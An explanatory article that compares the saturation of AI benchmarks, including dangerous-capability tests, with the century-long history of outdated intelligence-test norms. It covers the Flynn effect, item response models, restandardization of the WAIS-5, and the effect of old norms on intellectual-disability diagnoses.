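# Benchmark Saturation and the History of Outdated Intelligence-Test Norms

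## What are test norms, ceilings and saturated benchmarks?

A test norm is a table that converts a raw score on a mental test, such as the number of correct answers, into a standing relative to a reference group that the publisher tested at a known date. Intelligence tests have relied on norms since the early twentieth century. Over that century, each generation answered more questions correctly than the last, a rise that psychologists call the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. The test publisher Pearson, working from Flynn's figures, puts the American rate at about 3 IQ points a decade. So the norms went out of date, and some tests became too easy for the most able people who took them. Testers responded by testing new reference groups and writing harder questions, and they argued over whether people had really become more intelligent.

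Benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which researchers compare AI models, become outdated much faster than intelligence-test norms. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), most saturate within years or even months, which means that the best models all score near the top and the scores no longer tell them apart. Some of these benchmarks test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network, so it matters a good deal whether they still work. Intelligence testers had most of a century to deal with a problem that looks similar. How similar it is depends on what the scores mean, and intelligence-test scores and benchmark scores mean rather different things.

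### Norms and the IQ score

A raw score means little by itself. Forty right answers out of sixty might be poor on an easy test and excellent on a hard one. To interpret scores, the publisher recruits a norm sample, the reference group whose results set the norms. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015), publishers of intelligence tests usually match this sample to the census on characteristics such as race and ethnicity, parental education, socioeconomic status and region. Examiners then give everyone the test under the same conditions, including scripted instructions. If a later examiner departs from the script, for example by giving a hint, the norms don't properly apply to the resulting score.

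The modern IQ score sets the average of the norm sample at 100 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, at 15. In its simplest form the conversion is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

where x is the person's raw score, and m and s are the average and the standard deviation of raw scores among people of about the same age in the norm sample. Suppose that the forty-year-olds in the sample averaged 40 right answers with a standard deviation of 8. A forty-year-old with 48 right then has an IQ of 115, and one with 32 right has an IQ of 85. About two thirds of the sample falls between those two scores, and about 2% lies above 130. (Publishers often start from the percentile of each raw score within a narrow age band and smooth the resulting table, because real scores don't spread as neatly as the formula assumes.)

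IQ is called a "quotient" because early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. David Wechsler, whose first test appeared in 1939, popularised scoring by distance from the average instead, and all the major tests now use that method.

An IQ score calculated this way shows a person's standing relative to others, not an amount of ability. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ points with inches and litres, for which zero means none and 100 units are twice 50. Somebody with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2% and somebody with an IQ of 100 is in the middle, but the first person is not 30% smarter than the second. Haier adds that a 3-point gain at the average does not equal a 3-point gain in the low 130s. Haier also calls IQ an interval scale,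 which is puzzling, because on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, a 3-point difference is the same size everywhere. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a paper about diagnosing learning disabilities, seems more consistent in treating IQ scores as ordinal at best, meaning that they rank people but do not determine the distances between them.

An IQ score ranks a person within a particular group. Lewis Terman of Stanford University normed the 1916 Stanford–Binet test on white, American-born people, mostly from California, Nevada and Oregon, so an IQ of 100 on that test meant average for that group. The score also depends on when the group was tested. Under the testing profession's standards, quoted in the lecture slides *Norms and Standardized Scores*, every report of a norming study should give the dates of testing, the population and the sampling procedure. If average performance rises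 by 3 IQ points a decade, a person whose raw score is average today would get 100 on current norms but about 106 on twenty-year-old norms, for the same answers.

### Benchmark scores and human baselines

The usual AI benchmark score is just the share of items the model answered correctly, with no reference group. Jo and Wilson (2025) observe in *Position* that nearly all AI evaluations report an average of this sort. Taking an average amounts to assuming that every question is equally informative about capability.

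Norm-referenced scores, such as IQs, compare a person with other people, while criterion-referenced scores compare a person with a fixed standard. A driving test is criterion-referenced, because a candidate's result doesn't depend on how well other people drive. A benchmark score looks more like a driving test result than an IQ, but most benchmarks have no pass mark. If a model gets 81% of the questions right, it is not obvious whether that is a good score.

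Readers often supply the missing standard with a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes to obtain it from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. This is very nearly a norm sample. Current practice falls far short of it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and found a human baseline in only 49. Only one report stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one stated the screen resolution. For chemical and biological evaluations, where it matters greatly whether "human level" means the level of a virologist or of a passer-by, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to state how many people took part, what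 qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and under what conditions they worked.

An IQ is calculated from a norm, so an outdated norm makes every IQ wrong. A human baseline, however good, plays no part in calculating a benchmark score. If the benchmark's makers chose an unrepresentative group of people for the baseline, the model's score of 81% is still correct, and only the comparison with humans is unreliable.

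A percentage score measures success on one set of questions, not an amount of ability, even though it doesn't depend on a reference group. As the percentage rises, it becomes a much worse measure of ability.

### Latent ability and the ceiling

Latent ability is the unobserved capacity that test scores are taken to reflect. Nobody can read it off directly. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, infer it from answers with the help of an item response model, a formula that gives the chance of a correct answer from the taker's ability and the item's difficulty. A common version is

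P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that the taker answers the item correctly, exp is the exponential function, θ (theta) is the taker's latent ability, and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. The larger the item's discrimination, a, the more sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance is exactly 50%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), an early application of these models to AI systems, gives the example of an agent of ability 4, which has an even chance on an item of difficulty 4. A longer version of the formula adds a term for lucky guesses, because a taker who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right.

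On a benchmark where every item has a = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives the expected scores of four models with abilities 0, 2, 4 and 6.

| Ability θ | Expected share correct | Gain over the row above | Expected errors in 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – | 500 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 points | 119 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 points | 18 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.6 points | 2 or 3 |

Each model in the table is 2 units of ability ahead of the one above it. Their scores are about 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%, so a reader who saw only the percentages would think progress had nearly stopped.

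Chance makes the problem worse. On a 100-item benchmark, the models of ability 4 and ability 6 differ by between one and two right answers on average, and luck alone typically moves the weaker model's score by more than one. A few wrong entries in the answer key would hide the difference. The models of ability 0 and ability 2 differ by 38 answers on average, while luck typically moves a score by about 5, so that difference is easy to detect.

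The ceiling of a test is the highest level of ability it can measure. In the formula the curve never quite reaches 100%, so the ceiling is not a sharp line. It lies where the remaining differences become too small to distinguish from noise, so a longer test made of the same kind of items has a slightly higher ceiling. Tests also have a floor. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and the much more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the ceiling, they expect that OpenAI's later reasoning models o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, although o3 is stronger.

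The "equal gains in ability" in the worked example are equal in units that are set by convention. Ho and colleagues fit the same S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Shifting or stretching the entire ability scale leaves every predicted score unchanged, so they had to fix one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. With a = 1, the formula does guarantee that each step of 2 units multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, about 7.4. Whether such steps are equal in some deeper sense is a separate question, much like whether a difference of 3 IQ points means the same thing everywhere on the IQ scale.

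The other caution is that psychometricians built these models for people, and the models treat a test-taker's mistakes as random noise around a true ability. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption. An AI system's answers shift with the wording of a question, the software settings and the surrounding context, so a single number θ is a rougher summary of its ability than of a person's.

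### Three ways for a test to go wrong with time

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use "stagnation" for benchmarks on which the top models are statistically indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. If five models all score around 30%, for example, there is still room to improve, and a new kind of model may well spread the scores out again. Models can also pass the human baseline without saturating a benchmark, since their scores may still differ measurably from one another. Akhtar and colleagues compute a saturation index from leaderboard scores, and 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they rate show high or very high saturation.

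People say of both IQ tests and benchmarks that they "wear out", and the phrase covers three events that call for different repairs.

Test norms become outdated when people taking the test do better than the norm sample did. The questions may still be good, and they still rank strong and weak test-takers in the right order. Only the table that converts raw scores to IQs is wrong. For example, an average person gets 106 instead of 100 on twenty-year-old norms. Testing a new norm sample corrects the table.

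A test has a ceiling when its questions are too easy for the most able test takers. Two people who answer every question correctly have given identical answers, so a new table of norms can't show which of them is more able. The tester needs harder questions to tell them apart.

A test stops measuring what it used to measure when the connection between score and ability changes. Coaching and leaked questions can both change it. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty checks that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether the projects were in a model's training data. Such a change can happen while scores are still well below the maximum, so it may not be apparent from the scores alone. The test then lacks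 measurement invariance, the condition that equal latent ability gives equal expected scores in every group or period.

A benchmark can have more than one of these problems at once. If scores on a coding test rise from 60% to 97% in a year, the best models may have reached the test's ceiling, and some of the rise may also come from questions they had already seen, and new norms would not fix either problem.

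The distinction matters in practice for dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can do things such as help make a biological weapon, attack computer systems or carry out AI research by itself. A capability threshold is a level of such an ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic, for instance, stated in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research and development. A rule-out is an argument that a model is below a threshold because it fails tests that a model above the threshold would pass. This argument doesn't work for a model at a test's ceiling, because the model hardly ever fails. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic could no longer use its rule-out methods for autonomous research tasks with that earlier model and relied on a survey of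 its employees.

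## How did testers discover that people had outgrown the norms?

Psychologists were publishing evidence of rising test scores by the 1930s, about half a century before the field accepted that norms in many countries were going out of date. Lynn (2013), in *Who discovered the Flynn Effect?*, credits a largely forgotten 1936 paper by Runquist with the discovery and thinks "the Runquist effect" would be the proper name. The early papers correctly reported gains in children too young for school, no further increase during the school years, and larger gains on non-verbal tests than on verbal ones.

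### Gains that looked local

Rises in test scores were easy to explain away because they usually came from comparing two different groups of people. If the second group did better, the testers might have happened to recruit more able people. The sample behind the 1916 Stanford–Binet norms, for instance, did not represent the whole country, so when Merrill's 1938 report on the new version of the test showed a rise, anyone could blame the samples. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, write that until the mid-twentieth century researchers mainly put rising scores down to sampling error or statistical artefacts.

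In 1948 the psychologist Read Tuddenham made a larger comparison, using versions of Army Alpha, a written test from the First World War. American soldiers of the Second World War scored higher than those of the First. According to an article in Vidya, the magazine of a high-IQ society, the gain was 4.4 points a decade, faster than most later estimates for the United States. Tuddenham suggested that the causes were more schooling, better health and nutrition, and more familiarity with tests. A reader could accept all of these explanations and still think the gain concerned only American recruits, not mental tests in general.

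In 1932 and again in 1947, the Scottish Council for Research in Education set out to give every eleven-year-old in Scotland the same test. It reached 87,498 children the first time and 70,805 the second. According to *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*, the council acted partly at the urging of the Eugenics Society, out of worry that average intelligence was falling because less intelligent parents were having more children. Instead, the average had risen. This result should have been harder to dismiss, because nearly every child took the same test, so neither a lucky sample nor easier questions could account for much of the rise. But the investigators never agreed on a cause, and the finding was still treated as one about Scottish children.

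Evidence of rising scores was in print well before anyone put it together. Pietschnig and Voracek name Schaie and Strother, in 1968, as the first to treat changes in IQ scores as cohort effects, meaning differences between people born at different times. Most other researchers who found gains attributed them to a particular group, country or kind of test.

### The tables in the publishers' manuals

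In *Searching for Justice* (1999), Flynn attributes his part in the discovery more to accident than to insight. In 1981 he was studying American military tests, on which black recruits had been gaining on white ones, and he wanted to know whether those tests correlated with ordinary IQ tests. He found nothing about the military in the manuals of the Wechsler and Stanford–Binet tests, but every manual had a table comparing the publisher's new test with the previous version, based on people who had taken both.

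The publishers printed these tables to show that the old and new tests correlated highly. A correlation measures how similarly two tests rank people. It stays the same if everybody scores 8 points higher on one of them, so publishers checking the correlation had no particular reason to worry about the averages.

Flynn looked at the averages and found that, in every case, people had scored higher on the older test. Those who averaged 100 on the WISC-R, the revised Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, averaged 108 on the original WISC. The WISC-R norms dated from 1972 and the WISC norms from 1947 and 1948.

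The same children took both tests, so the 8-point difference must come from the norms, not from a difference between two groups of children. A child who scores 100 on the WISC-R has done as well as the average child in the 1972 norm sample. If that child scores 108 on the WISC, then the average child of 1972 performed 8 points (a little over half a standard deviation) above the average child of 1947–48. This is a gain of roughly a third of a point a year over about 25 years.

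Flynn calls rising performance among white Americans "the only possible explanation", which is a bit strong, because an unrepresentative norm sample in either year would also produce a gap. But sampling mistakes should make the older test look harder about as often as easier, and in the manuals the gap always went in the same direction.

*To g or Not to g?* (2026) shows the effect in later WISC data, from 1,187 children tested between 1957 and 1999 on three versions of the test. Average IQ rose from earlier-born to later-born children and fell when a newer version with newer norms came in. Comparing test versions makes the gains look larger on the non-verbal part of the test, but comparing birth cohorts gives a modest difference in the opposite direction. Tables like those in the manuals therefore seem better at showing that scores rose than at showing which part of the test they rose on.

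When Flynn submitted the evidence from the manuals to the *Harvard Educational Review*, the reviewer and the editor found it fragmentary and unconvincing. He then tried to find every study in which the same people had taken two or more Wechsler or Stanford–Binet tests. He published the results in 1984 and added to them in 1987, by which time he had 73 studies with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. White Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.30 a year. The rate was fairly steady and similar at all ages.

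The 14-point gain from 1932 to 1978 comes from many comparisons like the one between the WISC and the WISC-R, because nobody had given one test to Americans in both years. Each comparison measures the distance between two norm samples. In a simple chain of such comparisons, an unrepresentative sample distorts the total only if it is the first or last. If the 1947–48 sample, in the middle, was 2 points weaker than the population, the gain before that date would look 2 points too small and the gain after it 2 points too large, so the errors would cancel.

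### Jensen's four demands

Arthur Jensen was the best-known defender of the view that intelligence tests measure g, the general factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He told Flynn privately what evidence it would take to make the case. There were four demands:

1. The samples should be comprehensive, as when an army tests everyone who registers for the draft. This would remove the worry about biased norm samples.

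2. The test should stay unaltered from one generation to the next, and the estimate should rest on raw scores. A comparison of IQs from two versions of a test depends on two sets of norms and two sets of questions.

3. The test takers should be mature. Jensen suspected that children were only developing faster than their parents had, in which case the two generations would score about the same once both were fully grown.

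4. The tests should be culture-reduced, which means that they should depend as little as possible on what people learn at school. Wechsler and Stanford–Binet tests include questions on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, so better schooling could raise scores on them without any gain in intelligence.

Jensen had Raven's Progressive Matrices in mind for the fourth demand. Each item is a pattern of abstract shapes with a piece missing, and the test taker chooses the piece that completes it. Jensen considered such tests the purest measure of g and expected no gains on them. Flynn also expected negligible gains.

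Flynn asked for data from every country that had military mental testing or a testing organisation. The Dutch figures arrived in November 1984, and Flynn calls them "a bombshell" in *Solving the IQ Puzzle*. His 1987 paper covered 14 nations, and he later extended the data to 20. The largest gains were on Raven's and similar tests, where both men had expected little or no gain.

Some of the 14 countries met Jensen's demands better than others. The best Raven's data came from the armed forces of the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway and Israel, which had tested nearly whole cohorts of young adults. These samples were comprehensive, at least for men, and the recruits' age addressed the suspicion that children were merely developing earlier. The Scottish surveys had met the demands for full coverage and an unaltered test decades earlier, but they tested eleven-year-olds and so could not rule out faster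 development.

### The Dutch conscripts

The Dutch military tested young men on the same 40 Raven's items from 1952 to 1981/82. Flynn's 1987 paper reports that the share who got more than 24 right rose from 31.2% to 82.2% over that period.

To turn these shares into IQ points, assume that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in both years. If 31.2% of men are above a mark, the mark lies 0.49 standard deviations above the average. If 82.2% are above it, it lies 0.92 standard deviations below the average. The mark itself hasn't moved, since 24 right answers are 24 right answers in any year. So the average must have risen by

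0.49 + 0.92 = 1.41 standard deviations

With 15 IQ points to the standard deviation, that comes to about 21 points. Flynn gives 21.1.

This method counts only how many men passed a fixed mark, so a man with 39 right answers is treated the same as a man with 29. This is a big advantage because the result isn't affected if many of the later recruits got nearly everything right.

The calculation depends strongly on the shape of the curve, because it assumes that scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both years. If the spread in 1981/82 were instead a fifth smaller than in 1952, the gain would be 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.92, or about 1.23 of the 1952 standard deviations, which is 18.4 points. This moderate change in the spread takes nearly 3 points off the estimate but leaves most of the gain.

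Flynn's other estimate, a gain of 18.05 points, compares sons with their own fathers, who had taken the test as young men themselves. Flynn used the median, which is the score of the man in the middle, instead of the average because the test had become too easy by the 1980s. Many sons scored close to the maximum of 40. Some of them could presumably have solved harder items, and the average would have missed this extra ability. The ceiling doesn't affect the median as long as the man in the middle scores below it. The gain equals 1.20 standard deviations, so on a bell curve the typical son would outscore about 89% of the fathers' generation.

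The father–son estimate depends on its own assumptions. The older group includes only fathers whose sons the military tested. If those men were unusual for their generation, the estimate is somewhat off, and the direction of the error isn't obvious. Converting the difference in raw scores into IQ points also requires a measure of how widely scores spread. A ceiling on the test reduces that spread as well as the average, so the fathers' scores are the safer source for the measure.

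Both estimates depend on the 40 items having measured the same thing in 1982 as in 1952. If young men had become familiar with puzzles of this type, more of them would pass the mark without being any better at reasoning in general. Comprehensive samples and raw scores can't rule this out. They leave little doubt that Dutch men got far better at answering the items, but Flynn and Jensen continued to disagree about what kind of improvement that was.

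By 1982 the Dutch test had both outdated norms and a low ceiling. The 1952 norms would have given the average recruit an IQ of about 120, and the test had too few difficult questions for the best recruits. Flynn could still measure the change in the average fairly well, but the same data are much weaker evidence of whether the most able men of 1982 were further ahead of the most able men of 1952.

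Belgium and Israel showed similar gains, 18 to 20 points in a generation. Norway kept pace until 1968, then slowed to 7.5 points a generation. Merging the data from the four countries gives a steady rise of about 6 points a decade, twice the American rate on Wechsler and Stanford–Binet tests.

British data go back further, but interpreting them takes more guesswork. John Raven plotted, by year of birth, the scores of people aged 25 to 65 who took the matrices test in 1942 and of others the same ages who took it in 1992. Ninety percent of those born in 1877 scored below the fifth percentile of those born in 1967. Flynn used the fifth percentile because critics suspected that the 1992 scores were inflated, and Raven had good evidence that the bottom half of the distribution was sound. But the people born in 1877 were 65 when they took the test, and performance on Raven's declines in old age,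 so the comparison exaggerates the gain. Flynn thinks it is difficult to defend lowering the 90% estimate below 70%. If 70% of the 1877 group scored below the fifth percentile, an IQ of about 75, and their scores followed the usual bell curve, their average IQ was about 67. Even this cautious estimate implies a gain of some 33 points between people born 90 years apart.

### How fast scores rose, and where they stopped

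For a long time the standard figure was 3 IQ points a decade, although it came from American data alone. In *The Flynn Effect*, Trahan and colleagues (2014) pooled 285 studies in which people had taken two tests normed at different times, the design Flynn had found in the test manuals. The average gain was 2.3 points a decade overall and 2.9 for modern Wechsler and Stanford–Binet tests.

Pietschnig and Voracek used a broader set of data, with 271 samples from 31 countries and almost 4 million people, covering 1909 to 2013. They estimate a gain of 2.8 points a decade for full-scale IQ, the overall score on a test with several parts. Over the whole period, this adds up to about two standard deviations. Changes in individual samples ranged from a loss of 0.76 points a year to a gain of 1.98, but about nine in ten were gains.

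Adults gained more than children, which counts against Jensen's suspicion about early development. If a generation had only matured sooner, its gains should be largest in childhood and disappear by adulthood. The pattern also differs from Flynn's American result, where gains were similar at all ages.

The pace was much less even than a single rate suggests. Pietschnig and Voracek fitted the trend with a series of straight lines and estimated from the data where the slope changed. They did this separately for fluid tests, which require reasoning but little prior knowledge, and crystallized tests, which require knowledge, such as the meanings of words.

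| Fluid tests | IQ points a year | Crystallized tests | IQ points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 0.93 | 1912–1937 | 0.26 |
| 1935–1938 | 0.58 | 1937–1948 | 0.04 |
| 1938–1952 | 0.20 | 1948–1962 | 0.36 |
| 1952–1985 | 0.43 | 1962–1987 | 0.30 |
| 1985–2013 | 0.22 | 1987–2011 | 0.04 |

Multiplying each rate by its number of years gives a total gain of about 35 points for fluid tests and 20 for crystallized ones. Both kinds of gain slowed sharply around the Second World War and recovered afterwards. Pietschnig and Voracek suggest that poor nutrition and wartime stress may be responsible, though they did not test this directly. I would not read much into the exact turning points, since a period as short as 1935–1938 probably has few samples.

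 The slowdown since the 1980s is firmer, because it appears in both columns and in the full-scale scores as well.

In some countries the gains have stopped or reversed. Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies in which scores levelled off in Norway and Sweden and fell in Denmark and Finland. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. It also cites a broader synthesis that found declines in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. Some of those 13 declines are old, with the earliest centred on about 1920, so scores are not necessarily still falling in all 13 countries.

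A publisher can't keep old norms and simply subtract 3 points for every decade of their age. That correction would be too small for Dutch recruits taking Raven's in 1982 and too large for a vocabulary test in the 2000s. Where scores have fallen since the norms were set, the average person already scores below 100 on the old norms, so subtracting points would move the score in the wrong direction.

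## What does restandardizing a test correct, and what does it leave wrong?

Subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct an old norm table, so publishers replace it. They test a new norm sample and set its average to 100 again, usually after revising some of the items. This process, called restandardization, correctly shows how a test taker compares with people today. It doesn't change the scores already in school files and court records, and it hides the rise in performance that made it necessary.

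American publishers used to revise intelligence tests less often. The WISC of 1949 went about 25 years without a revision, and so did the first version of Wechsler's test for adults. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, put the usual interval today at 10 to 15 years. They attribute the shorter interval to complaints from clinicians who knew about the Flynn effect, and to a series of death-penalty cases in which a few IQ points could decide whether a state was allowed to execute someone.

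### How Pearson renormed the adult test

The WAIS-5, the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, came out in August 2024. It replaced the WAIS-IV, whose norms dated from 2007–08.

The WAIS-5 changed some of the content of the WAIS-IV. Its full-scale IQ comes from seven subtests instead of ten, including vocabulary, block patterns and a task of putting digits in order. Mental arithmetic no longer counts towards it. Subtests of working memory and processing speed now make up about 29% of the full-scale score, down from 40%.

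Between February 2023 and January 2024, Pearson's examiners tested a norm sample of 2,020 people aged 16 to 90. Pearson stratified the sample, recruiting set proportions of each sex, ethnicity, education level and region to match the census bureau's 2022 figures. Each age band up to 69 had 180 people, and each band from 70 up had 100.

The norm for a 40-year-old depends mainly on the 180 people in one age band, not on all 2,020. The average of 180 scores has a standard error of 15/√180, or 1.1 IQ points. A brand-new norm for one age group can therefore easily be a point out. (Stratifying the sample and smoothing the table across neighbouring bands both reduce the error somewhat.)

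After converting raw scores so that every age band averaged 100, Pearson still had to show how the new WAIS-5 related to the old WAIS-IV. It had 186 people take both tests, about four weeks apart on average, with some taking the old test first and the rest taking the new one first.

The order alternates because people do better on a second sitting. Suppose the old test gives IQs d points higher than the new one, and practice adds p points to whichever test comes second. The gap will be d − p for people who take the old test first and d + p for people who take the new test first. If practice helps equally in both orders, its effect cancels and the average of the two gaps is d.

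People under 70 who took the WAIS-5 twice scored 3.7 points higher the second time, which is more than the difference in scores between the WAIS-5 and the previous edition. If everyone had taken the old edition first, a practice effect of that size would have made the new one look easier.

### A smaller gain than expected

The 186 people scored 1.9 points higher on the WAIS-IV than on the WAIS-5, or 1.2 points a decade. At the traditional rate of 3 points a decade, the difference would have been nearly 5 points. The rate was also 1.2 points a decade among 98 sixteen-year-olds who took the WAIS-5 and the current children's test, the WISC-V.

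| Tests compared | People | Average IQ, older test | Average IQ, newer test | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIS-III and WAIS-IV | 240 | 102.9 | 100.0 | 2.6 |
| WAIS-III and WAIS-IV, low-scoring adults | 49 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 2.8 |
| WAIS-IV and WAIS-5 | 186 | 101.6 | 99.7 | 1.2 |
| WISC-V and WAIS-5, age 16 | 98 | 100.4 | 99.2 | 1.2 |

The agreement between the two WAIS-5 studies, which Winter and colleagues treat as a degree of cross-validation, provides less support than it appears to. The two tests that the sixteen-year-olds took correlate at 0.87, so the difference between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points. With 98 people, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about 1.5 points either way, so the results are consistent with anything from no gain to 2.7 points a decade.

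The adult study is more precise, because it had more people and the two tests correlate at 0.92. A rough calculation that allows for sampling error in the 186 people and in both norm samples gives a gain of between 0.4 and 2 points a decade. So sampling error probably can't explain the whole shortfall from 3 points a decade.

The change in the test's content might explain the smaller gain. Scores on different subtests have risen at very different rates, so a full-scale IQ built from a different mix of subtests can show a different gain even if nothing about the people has changed. Winter and colleagues say this competes with the explanation that the Flynn effect is fading. The pandemic also fell between the two norm samples. If it left adults performing a little below their usual level in 2023, the gain since 2007–08 would look smaller than the longer trend. Neither study included anyone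 under 16, so we won't know how fast children are gaining until the next WISC.

### What the new average hides

The average American scored 100 on the WISC in 1947–48, 100 on the WISC-R in 1972, and 100 on each later edition in the year of its norms. The norm tables alone therefore can't show whether people improved, declined or stayed the same. The trend appears only in data from people who took both an old and a new edition. For adults between 2007–08 and 2023, most of that data comes from 186 people.

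Pearson's manual for the WAIS-5 gives the test-takers' average scores on the two tests. Winter and colleagues subtracted one average from the other, much as Flynn had done with the manuals of the 1970s. The Dutch army did not need to compare different tests, because it could compare raw scores on an unchanged one.

The average score on a test rises gradually above 100 as its norms age, then drops back at once when a new edition arrives. Plotted over several editions, the averages form a sawtooth pattern rather than a steady rise.

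American special education is a good place to look for this pattern because schools must re-evaluate the children at least every three years. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* (Kanaya and Ceci, 2018) compares the scores of 109 children with that diagnosis who had each taken two tests from the WISC series. The children were selected from records of more than 11,000 assessments in nine school districts.

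| First test, then second test | Children | Average change in IQ |
|---|---|---|
| WISC-R, then WISC-R | 69 | +1.8 |
| WISC, then WISC-R | 15 | −3.8 |
| WISC-R, then WISC-III | 25 | −7.6 |

Across all 109 children the average fell only from 85.9 to 84.8, so a school official who looked only at the overall figure would have seen nothing odd. The individual numbers are rough because the groups are small. With 15 children, a drop of 3.8 points could well be chance, and the rise of 1.8 on unchanged norms is not clearly different from zero. The drop of 7.6 points is too large to be chance, though it may overstate the true effect. The WISC-R norms dated from 1972 and the WISC-III norms from about 1989, so the expected drop was about 5 points.

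A much larger 2003 study by Kanaya and colleagues fits that expectation better. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reports that it covered 8,944 special-education assessments from 1989 to 1995, the years around the switch to the WISC-III. Children scoring near 70 lost almost 6 points on average when they moved to the new test. Among those who changed tests, the share scoring just below 70 and recommended for special education tripled. Children who took the old test twice showed no such increase.

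In the 2018 study, by contrast, the falling IQs had no detectable effect on who kept the diagnosis of emotional disturbance, probably because this diagnosis doesn't depend on an IQ cutoff. A group of 109 children may also be too small to reveal a modest effect.

### Gains embedded in age norms

The sawtooth comes from norms that stay fixed while people change. Age norms have a related error even when they are new, which the psychologists Patrick O'Keefe and Joseph Rodgers drew attention to in 2020. Publishers test people of all ages in the same year, so the 70-year-olds in a norm sample were born 50 years before the 20-year-olds. If each generation does better than the last, part of the difference in raw scores between the two groups comes from when they were born, not how old they are. Nobody can separate the two parts using the norm table alone.

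A woman who is 20 and exactly average when Pearson norms a test takes the same test again ten years later. The norm table now compares her with people who were 30 when the test was normed, and who were therefore born ten years before her. If performance rises by 0.3 points for each later year of birth and she has kept pace with her own generation, she will score about 103. A researcher who follows a thousand people like her will find that they all gain 3 points in their twenties, and may well credit university or work, although none of them has moved relative to people of the same age.

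The opposite mistake is also possible. Graham and Plucker (2001) point out that comparing today's old people with today's young people exaggerates how much reasoning ability declines with age. They cite John Raven's view that the losses are minimal when old people are compared with the young people of 50 years earlier. That seems too strong, since Flynn had to allow for a real decline in old age when he interpreted Raven's data. But much of the apparent decline in a norm table must be a difference between generations.

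Comparisons between groups also go wrong if the groups are scored against norms from different years. Graham and Plucker describe researchers who compared a group of Chinese Americans with an earlier generation of white Americans and concluded that the group was an intellectual elite, when its IQs were ordinary.

### An old norm and a fixed cutoff

A few points of inflation matter a lot for IQ scores near 70, the traditional cutoff for intellectual disability (formerly called mental retardation), but hardly at all for a score of 104. The diagnosis requires low intellectual functioning, serious limitations in everyday skills such as communication and self-care, and onset in childhood. For the first requirement, clinicians generally look for an IQ about two standard deviations below average.

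When a test's norms are new, an IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below the average, and on a bell curve 2.3% of people score lower. If performance then rises by 0.3 points a year, the average person scores 107.5 on those norms after 25 years. A score of 70 is then 37.5 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, below the average, and only 0.6% of people score lower. Nearly three quarters of the people who would meet the IQ criterion on current norms don't meet it on the old ones.

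| Age of norms | Share below 70, at 0.3 points a year | Share below 70, at 0.12 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| New | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 years | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 15 years | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 25 years | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The right-hand column uses the rate from the WAIS-5 studies. Both columns are based on the assumption that scores rise equally at every level, so that people near 70 gain as much as people near 100.

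Graham and Plucker, citing Flynn, write that the number of American children officially classified as mentally retarded fell from 8.8 million in 1947 to 2.6 million in 1972 because the WISC norms had stayed the same for 25 years. These figures are presumably estimates of how many people would fall below the cutoff. They can't be counts of real diagnoses, since 8.8 million would have been nearly a fifth of the country's children. Their ratio is 3.4 to 1, close to the 3.7 to 1 calculated above.

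Winter and colleagues mention that pupils leaving high school, who move to the adult test at 16, can miss the cutoff for intellectual disability if that test's norms are out of date. Their diagnosis may then change to learning disability, and they may lose public support that they would otherwise get as adults. The psychologist Matthew Scullin, who co-wrote the 2003 study, told Science News that for some years after a new edition comes out, two equally able children in the same classroom could get different diagnoses because they took different tests.

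New norms don't always produce a clear rise in diagnoses, because other things change too. Frank Gresham, an educational psychologist outside the study, noted that over the previous 20 years schools had diagnosed intellectual disability less and less often and learning disability far more often, largely to avoid a stigmatising label.

### IQ scores in death-penalty cases

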